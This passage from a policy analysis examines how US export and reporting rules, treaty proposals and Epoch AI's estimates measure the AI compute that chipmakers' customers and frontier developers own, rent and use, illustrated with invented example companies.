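The 29-day figure holds only if the developer trains in the number format the regulator used to measure speed. If 50,000 H100s meet the test at their 8-bit speed but the developer trains in 16-bit numbers, the same amount of computation takes about 58 days at the same utilisation.

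A company with a cluster at the limit could therefore pass the order's training threshold within one or two months, so the hardware report is a useful early warning. It cannot replace the training threshold, because a cluster a quarter as fast is well below the limit and still reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in about 116 days.

### The reporting rule proposed in 2024

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would keep the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, but drop the requirement that the machines be in one data centre and raise the networking speed threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s.

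BIS also excluded sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero. Chipmakers often advertise the speed with sparsity, which for the H100 is twice the ordinary figure, so including it would have extended the threshold to clusters of as few as 25,000 H100s. BIS counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which is the usual convention. Otherwise, a company could have halved its reported speed by counting the pair as one. The proposal still did not name a number format.

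US companies, citizens and residents would have had to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations or any qualifying cluster that they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them detailed questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them large technology firms.

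President Trump revoked the order four months later, and the rule never took effect.

### How the diffusion rule counted chips

In January 2025, BIS published a much more ambitious scheme, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or "diffusion rule". It would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. The rule sorted countries into three groups: close allies, countries facing the strictest controls (including China), and a large middle group. It aimed to control where computing power built up, so it had to count stocks of chips across countries and companies rather than the speed of single clusters.

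BIS counted compute in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because halving the bits doubles the speed. TPP thus avoids the cluster test's ambiguity about number format.

The rule's first test was chip performance. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, it required a licence worldwide for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of area was also high enough. The older A100 has a TPP of 4,992, slightly above the 4,800 threshold.

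Each middle-group country then had an allocation of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double this by giving the United States certain assurances. Hughes Hubbard & Reed describe the allocation as a cumulative installed base, so it did not renew each year. A country's basic allocation was therefore about as much hardware as one cluster at the 2023 order's limit, measured at 8-bit speed.

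Companies could apply for their own chip allocations, separate from the host country's. Under BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips a company received under a licence counted against the allocation of the country where it was building. Once the company became a "national" validated end user, it had its own limit in that country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) puts that limit at up to 320,000 chips through 2027.

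"Universal" validated end users, which had to be headquartered in the United States or a listed ally, faced percentage limits instead. They could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the allied countries, and less than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025).

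Suppose Corbel, the invented cloud company, is American and owns one million H100e. It could place up to 250,000 of them outside the allied group, and just under 70,000 in a single middle-group country, which is more than the country's own basic allocation. If Corbel bought another million for its US sites, its allowance abroad would double. BIS could not have enforced these limits by tracking exports alone, because they are percentages of the company's total stock.

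### Why the parent's headquarters mattered

Under the diffusion rule, BIS considered a buyer's location, its headquarters and the headquarters of its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), lets buyers in allied countries receive chips under a licence exception unless their headquarters or ultimate parent is outside the allied group.

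If two companies built identical data centres in an allied country, one locally owned and the other a subsidiary of a company from the middle group, only the locally owned company could use the exception. Without the parent test, a company could have avoided its own country's limit by buying through a subsidiary abroad. The rule treated subsidiaries of Chinese companies even more strictly, wherever they were.

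Because the rule counted hardware by owner, a foreign company could still try to rent the chips instead of buying them. BIS therefore required owners to certify, before receiving chips under this exception, that they would not provide companies from outside the allied group with cloud access for training certain controlled models without authorisation. The certification did not cover renting out chips to run finished models.

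### What US chip rules require after the rescission

The Trump administration announced the end of the diffusion rule in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply. In its announcement, BIS (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. It promised a replacement and told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule in the meantime.

Kirkland & Ellis (2025) explained that the earlier export controls stayed in force. These controls classify each chip by its performance and consider its destination and recipient. They set no national allocation, so an exporter does not have to ask how many chips the destination country already has. They also do not require a US company to report a large cluster in the United States.

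Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* describes a policy statement, issued with the rescission, warning that licence requirements can also apply when an exporter knows the chips will be used to train AI models. This trigger has no minimum amount of compute.

US export rules may again depend on how many chips a buyer orders. 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, a news item in circulation by March 2026, reports that the department wanted buyers of large quantities of AI chips to invest in American AI infrastructure. The department gave few details, but such a plan would use order size to set the price of access, not to identify frontier developers.

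### Limits in treaty proposals

Some researchers want much lower hardware thresholds as part of an international agreement to slow or stop frontier AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals. Four give compute thresholds, and three of those limit hardware as well as training. The fourth, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Koopmanschap, would prohibit training above 10²⁵ FLOP but sets no limit on hardware speed.

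The table pairs each hardware limit with the training limit of the same strictness. It converts speeds to H100s at their 16-bit peak and assumes 40 per cent utilisation. It includes the 2023 order for comparison.

| Proposal and effect | Hardware limit | In H100s | Training limit | Time to reach it on hardware at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, reporting | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 101,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days |
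| Aguirre, prohibition | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 101,000 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 289 days |
| Aguirre, licence | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,010 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days |
| Miotti and colleagues, prohibition | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,100 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.9 years |
| Miotti and colleagues, licence | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 101 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.9 years |
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 16 H100s | 16 | 10²² FLOP | 18 days |

When the time in the last column is long, the hardware limit constrains developers more than the limit on training compute does. Under the limits from Miotti and colleagues, a developer with the fastest permitted cluster would need almost eight years to train a prohibited model, so few would try. But the speed limit also rules out much smaller projects. Meta's 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B had a peak speed of 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is above the speed limit, although the training run used less than a twentieth of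 the prohibited total.

The limit of 16 H100s looks extremely low beside the others, but it makes more sense as a precaution against pooling than as a restriction on small owners working alone. Sixteen chips can pass Scher and colleagues' monitoring level of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, but they would need five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the same proposal prohibits training. A small owner working alone is therefore hardly a threat to the agreement. If a hundred such owners trained together without losing efficiency, their 1,600 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days.

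The drawback is that many more people fall under the rules. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary AI servers, which a university department or a hospital might own. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that enforcement becomes more expensive as thresholds fall, and they expect small hidden facilities to be the hardest part of any agreement to police. They also expect the necessary threshold to keep falling as training methods improve.

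### When separate sites are one cluster

The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal can lead to opposite results for the same equipment. In the table, the invented firm Harrow is American, and the machines inside each of its halls are networked at well above 300 Gbit/s.

| Harrow's hardware | Executive Order 14110 | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Two halls of 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 50 km apart, with a 400 Gbit/s link | No qualifying cluster | One cluster, if the link counts as "data center networking" |
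| The same two halls with a 200 Gbit/s link | No qualifying cluster | No qualifying cluster |
| Two such halls in one data centre with a 200 Gbit/s link | One cluster | No qualifying cluster |

Dropping the location test would have extended BIS's rule to companies that spread a training system over several sites. But the proposal's binding text refers to "data center networking", while the summary refers only to "networking", so Harrow could argue that the rule didn't cover a cable between two cities. Neither version specifies whether the speed applies to a single connection or to all the connections between two halls combined, so Harrow might lay four 100 Gbit/s lines and claim that none of them reached 300 Gbit/s.

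A networking test also assumes that large training runs need fast links, which is becoming less true. Koopmanschap and Barten list low-bandwidth training among the trends that make thresholds harder to maintain, and contributors in different countries trained INTELLECT-1 together, though on a small scale. A law could count every site working on the same run, regardless of the links between them, but it could then apply only once the run had started, which would remove the main advantage of a hardware threshold.

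### Idle and uninstalled chips

A test of theoretical maximum speed counts idle chips as long as they remain connected. If idle chips did not count, an owner could avoid reporting by switching off half its machines on the day of the count.

Chips that have not been installed are harder to classify. Suppose Harrow has one hall running at 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and the chips for a second in storage next door. Harrow does not yet possess a cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but under the 2023 order it might already have been "developing" one. The 2024 proposal was clearer because it would have required Harrow to notify BIS if it planned to finish the second hall within six months.

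Under the diffusion rule, BIS counted exports against a country's allocation from 1 January 2025, so a chip used up the allocation even if it sat in a warehouse. For some shipments to China and other restricted countries, the exporter had to report the planned cluster's total TPP "once the cluster is complete", so a large project could not appear small because only some of its chips had shipped. Exporters that used a separate exception for manufacturing and storage had to record, at least every six months, how many chips entered and left each facility.

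It is less clear when a chip should stop counting. The term "installed base" suggests that a country could subtract scrapped chips, whereas a running total of exports would never fall. The difference would have mattered after a few years, as owners replaced older chips.

### Several tenants in one building

Suppose Dunmore, the invented data centre operator, has three tenants, each with machines that together reach 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If every tenant has its own network, the building contains three clusters, none of which passes the limit. If one fast network joins all the machines, they form one cluster of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s under both the order and the proposal.

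Someone must then report the cluster. If Dunmore owns the machines and rents them out, it possesses the whole cluster and is the obvious one to report it, even though no tenant can use more than a third of it. If each tenant owns its share, nobody possesses enough to pass the limit. The order did not explain what to do in that case.

The diffusion rule dealt with this more directly. BIS told the owner of the chips to apply for validated status, which gave the regulator one company to hold responsible. The rule acknowledged that other companies might own the building, guard it, secure the systems or use the computing power. An owner that could not vouch for everything itself had to name those companies, and BIS could demand written assurances from them.

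For a regulator worried about training, the most useful figure would be the largest share of the machines that one customer can use for a single job. Dunmore's total is also useful, because two leases could end and the third tenant could take over the whole building. A regulator could not use either figure to identify a developer that rented 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s from each of three cloud companies in different places. That developer could use a total of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s while every cluster it used stayed below the limit.

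## How much compute each developer owns, rents and uses

Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. OpenAI owned almost none but probably used slightly more than Google's AI laboratory did. These estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes separate figures for chip owners and chip users, both measured in H100-equivalents (H100e).

### Owners and users

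Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that came from TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself.

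Epoch AI has no access to the companies' purchase records, so it starts from the chipmakers' sales and divides them among the buyers. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't give each customer's share. Epoch's *Methodology* infers those shares from analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. For 2025, it assigns about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales to Microsoft, 13 per cent to Meta, and 9 per cent each to Amazon and Google.

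When a laboratory rents a chip from a cloud company, Epoch AI's data on chip owners counts the chip as the cloud company's. Epoch also assigns some chips to a technology company even though outside investors own part of them through a joint venture. Epoch's *FAQ* calls this approach informal and advises against using the figures to value a company's assets.

Epoch's data on compute users covers five developers and counts the compute available to each for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns it. It excludes chips that a parent company rents to others or uses for unrelated work. "Used" here means available for use, because Epoch does not estimate how often the chips sit idle.

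The table compares ownership and use figures for the end of 2025. The use figures and the ownership figures for Google, Meta and SpaceX come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The other ownership figures come from longform.social's repost of a press article on Epoch's data.

| Company | Owned, million H100e | Its AI developer | Used, million H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
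| OpenAI | Almost none | OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google | 4.98 | Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | Almost none | Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta | 2.31 | Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceX | 0.55, at its main sites | SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.79 |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 | Own laboratory | No estimate | |
| Amazon | About 2.5 | Own laboratory | No estimate | |
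| Oracle | Just over 1 | None listed | No estimate | |

Epoch calculates the intervals by giving each uncertain input a range of values, then repeating the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. The published estimate is the median result, and 90 per cent of the results fall inside the interval. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that the order of the two developers could easily be the other way round.

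For SpaceXAI, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives 615,000 H100e (interval 551,000 to 700,000) instead of 635,000. SpaceXAI probably ranks fifth on either figure.

A regulator that set a hardware threshold by ownership would rank Google and Microsoft highest and miss OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI would be at the top of a list based on use, but Microsoft and Amazon would be hard to place because little is known about how much compute their own laboratories use.

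### From electrical power to chips

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over several years, and it gave the figures in electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert these into H100e, Epoch has to decide what the power figure covers, which chips it runs and how much power each chip needs.

A data centre uses electricity for cooling and other equipment as well as for computers. Epoch thinks it 90 per cent likely that OpenAI's figure covers the computers alone. In the other 10 per cent of its simulations, Epoch divides the figure by between 1.1 and 1.7 to exclude cooling and other equipment. It also allows for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's count. Its median estimate for the computers is 1,950 megawatts, with an interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

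OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling about one quarter earlier, which allows time for installation. If H100s made up 60 per cent of Nvidia's sales, measured by the power they draw, Epoch assigns 60 of every 100 megawatts OpenAI added to H100s.

An H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and the equipment around it. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but provides 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e) of compute. OpenAI's 1,950 megawatts would have powered 1.34 million H100e if the company had used only H100s, or 2.36 million if it had used only GB200s. Epoch assumes a mix of chips, which gives 1.74 million.

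The power estimate can be checked against OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch converts this spending to 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, 6 per cent below the power estimate. The two methods agree less well a year earlier, when spending gives 506,000 H100e and power gives 384,000. Epoch prefers the power figures because they require fewer assumptions.

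### From spending to chips

For Anthropic at the end of 2024, Epoch had no power figure at all. It had press reports that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. The conversion is:

H100e = yearly spending rate / (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The calculation needs the annual rate of spending on 31 December 2024, which was higher than the year's $2.5 billion total because spending was rising fast. If spending had grown by a steady percentage through 2024 and 2025, the year-end rate would have been about $4 billion a year. Epoch thinks that more of the growth came later in 2025, which lowers its median estimate to $3.58 billion.

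The price is harder to establish. One-year rentals of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. Anthropic probably paid less because it signed long contracts and also used cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google, so Epoch settles on $1.95:

$3.58 billion / ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The 90 per cent interval is 145,000 to 298,000 H100e, and much of its width comes from uncertainty about the rental price. The same spending would rent 272,000 H100e at $1.50 an hour, but only 163,000 at $2.50. Some of the reported spending may also have gone on services other than chips.

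### From a parent's fleet to its laboratory

Google DeepMind neither publishes its power use nor pays a cloud company's bill that the press could report. Epoch therefore starts with everything Google owns and works down to the laboratory's part:

| Step | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Nvidia chips and TPUs that Google owns | 4.98 million H100e |
| Share of them installed and running | 69% |
| Running chips | 3.42 million H100e |
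| Share of running chips that DeepMind uses | 46% |
| DeepMind's compute | 1.58 million H100e |

The estimate that DeepMind's work took 46 per cent of Google's machine-learning compute matters most and has the weakest evidence. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. The cloud half includes chips rented to outsiders such as Anthropic and chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's work took 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half, which averages to 46 per cent. It admits to "significant guesswork" and gives an interval of 32 to 67 per cent for the overall share.

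The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training uses about 40 per cent of all Google's compute, which is hard to reconcile with half going to the cloud business. Training would not count as cloud business, so it would have to come out of the other half, leaving only about 10 per cent for the consumer version of Gemini, search, advertising and everything else inside the company. Epoch notes this conflict but can't resolve it.

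The main difficulty in estimating Meta's frontier AI compute is separating it from the compute used for advertising. The systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram now include large transformer models, which run on the same kinds of chip as a chatbot. Epoch estimates that 1.72 million of Meta's 2.31 million H100 equivalents (H100e) were running and that Meta Superintelligence Labs used about 52 per cent of those. Epoch then adds about 91,000 H100e that Meta may have rented from cloud companies, which brings the lab's estimated total to 996,000.

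In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. The laboratory could still get more than half the chips, because the core business's share may include spending on things other than AI. Suppose AI takes 70 per cent of Meta's capital spending and the core business takes 51 per cent. If the 30 per cent that isn't for AI all belongs to the core business, advertising and recommendation systems take the remaining 21 per cent. That is 30 per cent of the AI spending, and the laboratory could have the other 70 per cent. Epoch's interval for the laboratory's share is therefore wide, from about a third to four fifths.

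The line between an AI lab and the rest of its company is also not always clear. Some of DeepMind's research may improve Google's advertising, and nobody outside Google knows how much. A law that counted only "frontier AI" compute would need a rule for classifying such work, and Google would have an incentive to label as much of it as possible as advertising.

The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has disclosed so much about its Colossus data centres near Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and the first phase of Colossus 2 had about 278,000. Epoch also allows for a one-in-three chance that part of the second phase was already running, and adds about 61,000 H100e for other sites and rented capacity.

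### Chips that are sold but not running

The owners data mostly counts chips when the chipmaker records the sale. Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, weeks or months before anyone can use them. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year said it had cut this to weeks. Overheating in GB200 racks delayed many installations by months in early 2025.

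Even a short delay between the sale and installation of chips greatly reduces how much compute is running, because the stock of chips grows so quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100e of AI chips had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million H100e were running by then if chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two.

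OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e were about 9 per cent of the chips sold and between 11 and 15 per cent of the chips running. The share of running chips is the right comparison because OpenAI's figure covers only working data centres. The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38 per cent of the running total if that total was 16 million, and 51 per cent if it was 12 million. Epoch concludes that the five developers probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute.

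Applying one average delay to all chips can also undercount those in use when sales are growing fast. Epoch gives the extreme case of two thirds of chips waiting a year in storage while the rest go straight into use. The chips used immediately would come largely from the most recent deliveries, which are also the biggest, and an average delay would count many of them as still in storage.

### Counting landlord and tenant once

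Suppose a cloud company called Corbel owns 500,000 H100e and rents 200,000 of them to a developer called Harrow, which owns another 20,000. Corbel also has an AI laboratory and an advertising business, and some of its chips are not yet installed.

| Chips | H100e | On the owners' list | On the users' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented to Harrow | 200,000 | Corbel | Harrow |
| In Corbel's laboratory | 100,000 | Corbel | Corbel's laboratory |
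| In Corbel's advertising business | 150,000 | Corbel | Corbel's advertising business |
| In crates | 50,000 | Corbel | Nobody yet |
| Harrow's own | 20,000 | Harrow | Harrow |
| Total | 520,000 | 520,000 | 470,000 in use, 50,000 waiting |

Each list is correct on its own, but adding Corbel's 500,000 H100e from the owners' list to Harrow's 220,000 from the users' list counts the rented chips twice. The total would be 720,000 H100e, when only 520,000 exist. Harrow would appear to have 31 per cent of all compute, when it has 47 per cent of the compute in use.

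A legal hardware threshold of 200,000 H100e for companies would cover Corbel but not Harrow if it counted chips owned. If it counted chips used, it would cover Harrow, and it would cover Corbel only if the advertising chips counted along with the laboratory's. Legislators therefore have to specify whether they mean the company that owns the chips or the one that uses them, just as they have to specify which company a training run is attributed to.

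Subletting makes the problem worse. Microsoft rents some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and then rents it to its own customers. If all three companies in such a chain announced their capacity, the same chip could be counted three times.

*State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (Air Street Press, 2026) avoids double counting by listing each cluster under the company that owns or operates it, and not again under its tenants. It also separates chips in use from those being installed or only announced. Epoch's data on owners likewise doesn't count rented compute under the tenant. In its data on users, Epoch subtracts the compute a parent company rents out before estimating how much the company's laboratory has.

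Double counting can also happen within a single list. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had given Oracle a separate entry without fully removing Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. Its *Changelog* (2026) for the owners data puts the error at about 1 million H100 equivalents, or 5 per cent of the world total.

The older figure of two thirds may have come from an inflated total, since five companies with 71 per cent of 20 million H100e would have only 68 per cent of 21 million. But Epoch already put the share above 70 per cent when it announced the owners data, nine days before the correction, so there may be another explanation.

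### When a cloud company runs the laboratory's model

A business can buy access to Claude from Anthropic, or from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which host the model in their own data centres. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models in the same way. These cloud companies use their chips to run a developer's model for paying customers, but the developer may not be able to redirect those chips to its own research.

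When cloud companies sell access to the two developers' models, Epoch counts the compute used as Anthropic's but not as OpenAI's, because the developers account for these sales differently. Anthropic records all the revenue as its own, pays for the computing and gives the cloud company a share of the proceeds. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20 per cent share of the revenue and did not pay for the computing. Under a new agreement in April 2026, it stopped receiving any share of Microsoft's sales. Epoch says its choice of how to count this compute could move the estimates by around 10 to 25 per cent.

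Epoch uses sales figures to estimate how much of Anthropic's compute went to models hosted by its cloud partners. Anthropic reportedly paid these partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of sales. Epoch assumes this was between 20 and 40 per cent of what customers spent, which puts total hosted sales between $900 million and $1.8 billion. Epoch uses roughly $1 billion, near the bottom of that range, and estimates that hosted models took about 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute. The percentage is small because most of Anthropic's computing budget that year went on research and training.

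The comparison between the two developers changes when both follow the same rule:

| Hosted compute | OpenAI, million H100e | Anthropic, million H100e | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Epoch publishes it | 1.74 (excluded) | 1.19 (included) | 68% |
| Excluded for both | 1.74 | 1.07 | 61% |
| Included for both | 2.18 | 1.19 | 55% |

The last row uses Epoch's high estimate for OpenAI, which adds 25 per cent. The table also assumes that the power figure behind Anthropic's 1.19 million includes hosted compute, but this is uncertain.

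In May 2026 Epoch left hosted compute out of both totals and suggested that including it would add roughly 25 per cent to each. By September it had included Anthropic's hosted compute in its main estimate, using a lower figure for it. Anyone comparing the May and September estimates could mistake part of this change in method for a change in Anthropic's capacity.

Whether to include hosted compute in a company's total depends on what the total is for. It belongs in a count of the chips that serve the company's models to the public. A regulator who wants to know how large a training run the company could start next month should probably leave it out, because the company may not control those chips.

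### Making one unit out of many chips

Epoch converts each chip to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2, which Anthropic uses heavily, reaches 1,299 trillion operations per second and counts as about two thirds of an H100.

If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed. A hypothetical chip with half the H100's 16-bit speed and no 8-bit mode would therefore count as a quarter of an H100, although it could do half as much work as an H100 in a training run that used 16-bit numbers.

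Peak speed also leaves out memory and software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which usually depends on how fast a chip calculates. When a model answers users' questions, the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory, so two fleets of equal H100e could serve quite different numbers of customers. Every total here includes chips that serve customers, so the comparison between OpenAI's Nvidia fleet and Anthropic's mixed one is less exact than it looks.

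The number of chips can be uncertain too. Epoch first estimated from the data centres it could observe that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It cut this to about 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data. The difference is about 0.7 million H100e, more than SpaceXAI's total estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

### Anthropic's 75 per cent and 42 per cent

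Evidence conflicts on how Anthropic's compute compared with OpenAI's in 2025. In a memo to investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of the year, about three quarters of its own 1.9. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42 per cent of OpenAI's $16.3 billion.

Epoch bases its estimate on the memo, with a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that Trainium2 chips drew about half the power. They give 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's other chips, so the fleet averages 865:

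1,377 megawatts × 865 H100e per megawatt ≈ 1.19 million H100e

OpenAI competes with Anthropic, so the memo is not a neutral source. But a company writing to its own investors has more reason to make a rival look small than large. If the memo is biased in that way, Anthropic's true share was above 75 per cent, which is even further from the spending figure.

Epoch suggests that Anthropic's spending may have risen late in the year, in which case a full-year total would understate its position in December. Newer evidence supports this. Anthropic filed a prospectus for a public share sale in October 2026, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), it lists computing costs of $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025. If the reported $6.8 billion for the year is right and covers the same costs, the second half cost about $4.5 billion,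 almost twice as much.

OpenAI's spending was also rising, though. Anthropic's computing cost another $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Steady growth between the two half-years would put its rate at the start of 2026 at about $12.6 billion a year. OpenAI's president has said the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and steady growth from $16.3 billion would put its rate at the start of 2026 at about $28 billion a year. Anthropic's rate would then be 45 per cent of OpenAI's, hardly more than before. To reach 75 per cent, Anthropic would have needed to spend about $21 billion a year.

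Cheaper chips can explain more of the difference. At those spending rates and Epoch's estimates of capacity, Anthropic would have paid about $1.21 per H100e-hour and OpenAI about $1.83. Anthropic's price would be about a third lower, which is a large but believable discount for a company that relies on Amazon's and Google's chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44 per cent less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed, although a customer also pays the cloud company's profit.

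Hosted models make the conflict slightly worse, because Anthropic's spending probably includes the compute for them, while OpenAI's does not. Without that compute, Anthropic's share of spending would be closer to 38 per cent than 42.

The data centres are the best evidence that Anthropic had a large fleet. Amazon built the Project Rainier campus in Indiana for Anthropic, and it held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, has about 200,000 H100e that Anthropic probably also uses. Anthropic also rented TPUs and Nvidia chips elsewhere. A total above one million H100e is therefore reasonable, but the exact ratio of its fleet to OpenAI's is uncertain.

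### Training, research and customers

OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training, and the other half to serve customers. In 2024, it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than for the final training runs that produced its models.

Anthropic's prospectus gives a more recent breakdown of its computing costs. According to Tom's Hardware, serving customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of these costs in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44 per cent a year earlier. At least 66 per cent went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it can move chips between uses when demand changes.

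These capacities are also very large relative to the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If OpenAI had put all 1.74 million H100e into one run at the H100's 16-bit speed and 40 per cent utilisation, it would have reached the threshold in about 40 hours. SpaceXAI would have needed less than five days. No developer would use its whole fleet this way, but any of the five has enough compute to pass the threshold, so capacity alone doesn't show which of them have trained a model above it.

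### New landlords and tenants in 2026

Several deals since the end of 2025 have changed who uses whose chips. In May 2026 Anthropic, one of the main competitors of SpaceX's AI laboratory, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. Until then, SpaceX had mainly kept its chips for its own use. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, now also rents from SpaceX.

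| Tenant | Landlord or supplier | Hardware | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Nvidia chips in Colossus 1 and 2 | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |
| Google | SpaceX | 110,000 chips, about 280,000 H100e | $920 million a month from October 2026 |
| Reflection AI, a start-up | SpaceX | Not stated | $150 million a month |
| Anthropic | Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Trainium and other chips | At least $110.0 billion |
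| Anthropic | Microsoft | Nvidia chips | At least $44.9 billion |
| Anthropic | Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google | TPUs on five-year leases | About $161.2 billion |

Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments totaling $276 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. But it pays only as the companies deliver that capacity, over many years. The $276 billion is therefore a poor guide to how many chips Anthropic has today, and it does not belong in the same total as chips already running.

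SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026. Anthropic took Colossus 1, which left SpaceXAI with about 1.1 million, minus whatever part of Colossus 2 Anthropic had also taken. Google then took another 280,000, but Epoch expects Colossus 2 alone to grow to about 1.8 million by early 2027.

Anthropic's share should grow as well. Its payments to SpaceX started at $1.25 billion a month and will reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Google's contract implies a price of about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, Anthropic could rent about 940,000 H100e for $3.1 billion a month, roughly half of what Epoch expects at Colossus 2. Anthropic may be paying a different price, but by early 2027 it could be using more of SpaceX's compute than SpaceX's own laboratory does.

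Either company can also cancel the arrangement on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in January and March 2027. A list of users from December 2026 might therefore be out of date by the following summer, even if nobody had bought, sold or moved any chips.

The Google contract also shows that the spending method can be badly wrong when prices change. At the $1.95 an hour that Epoch used for Anthropic in 2024, $920 million a month would pay for about 650,000 H100e, but the contract covers about 280,000.

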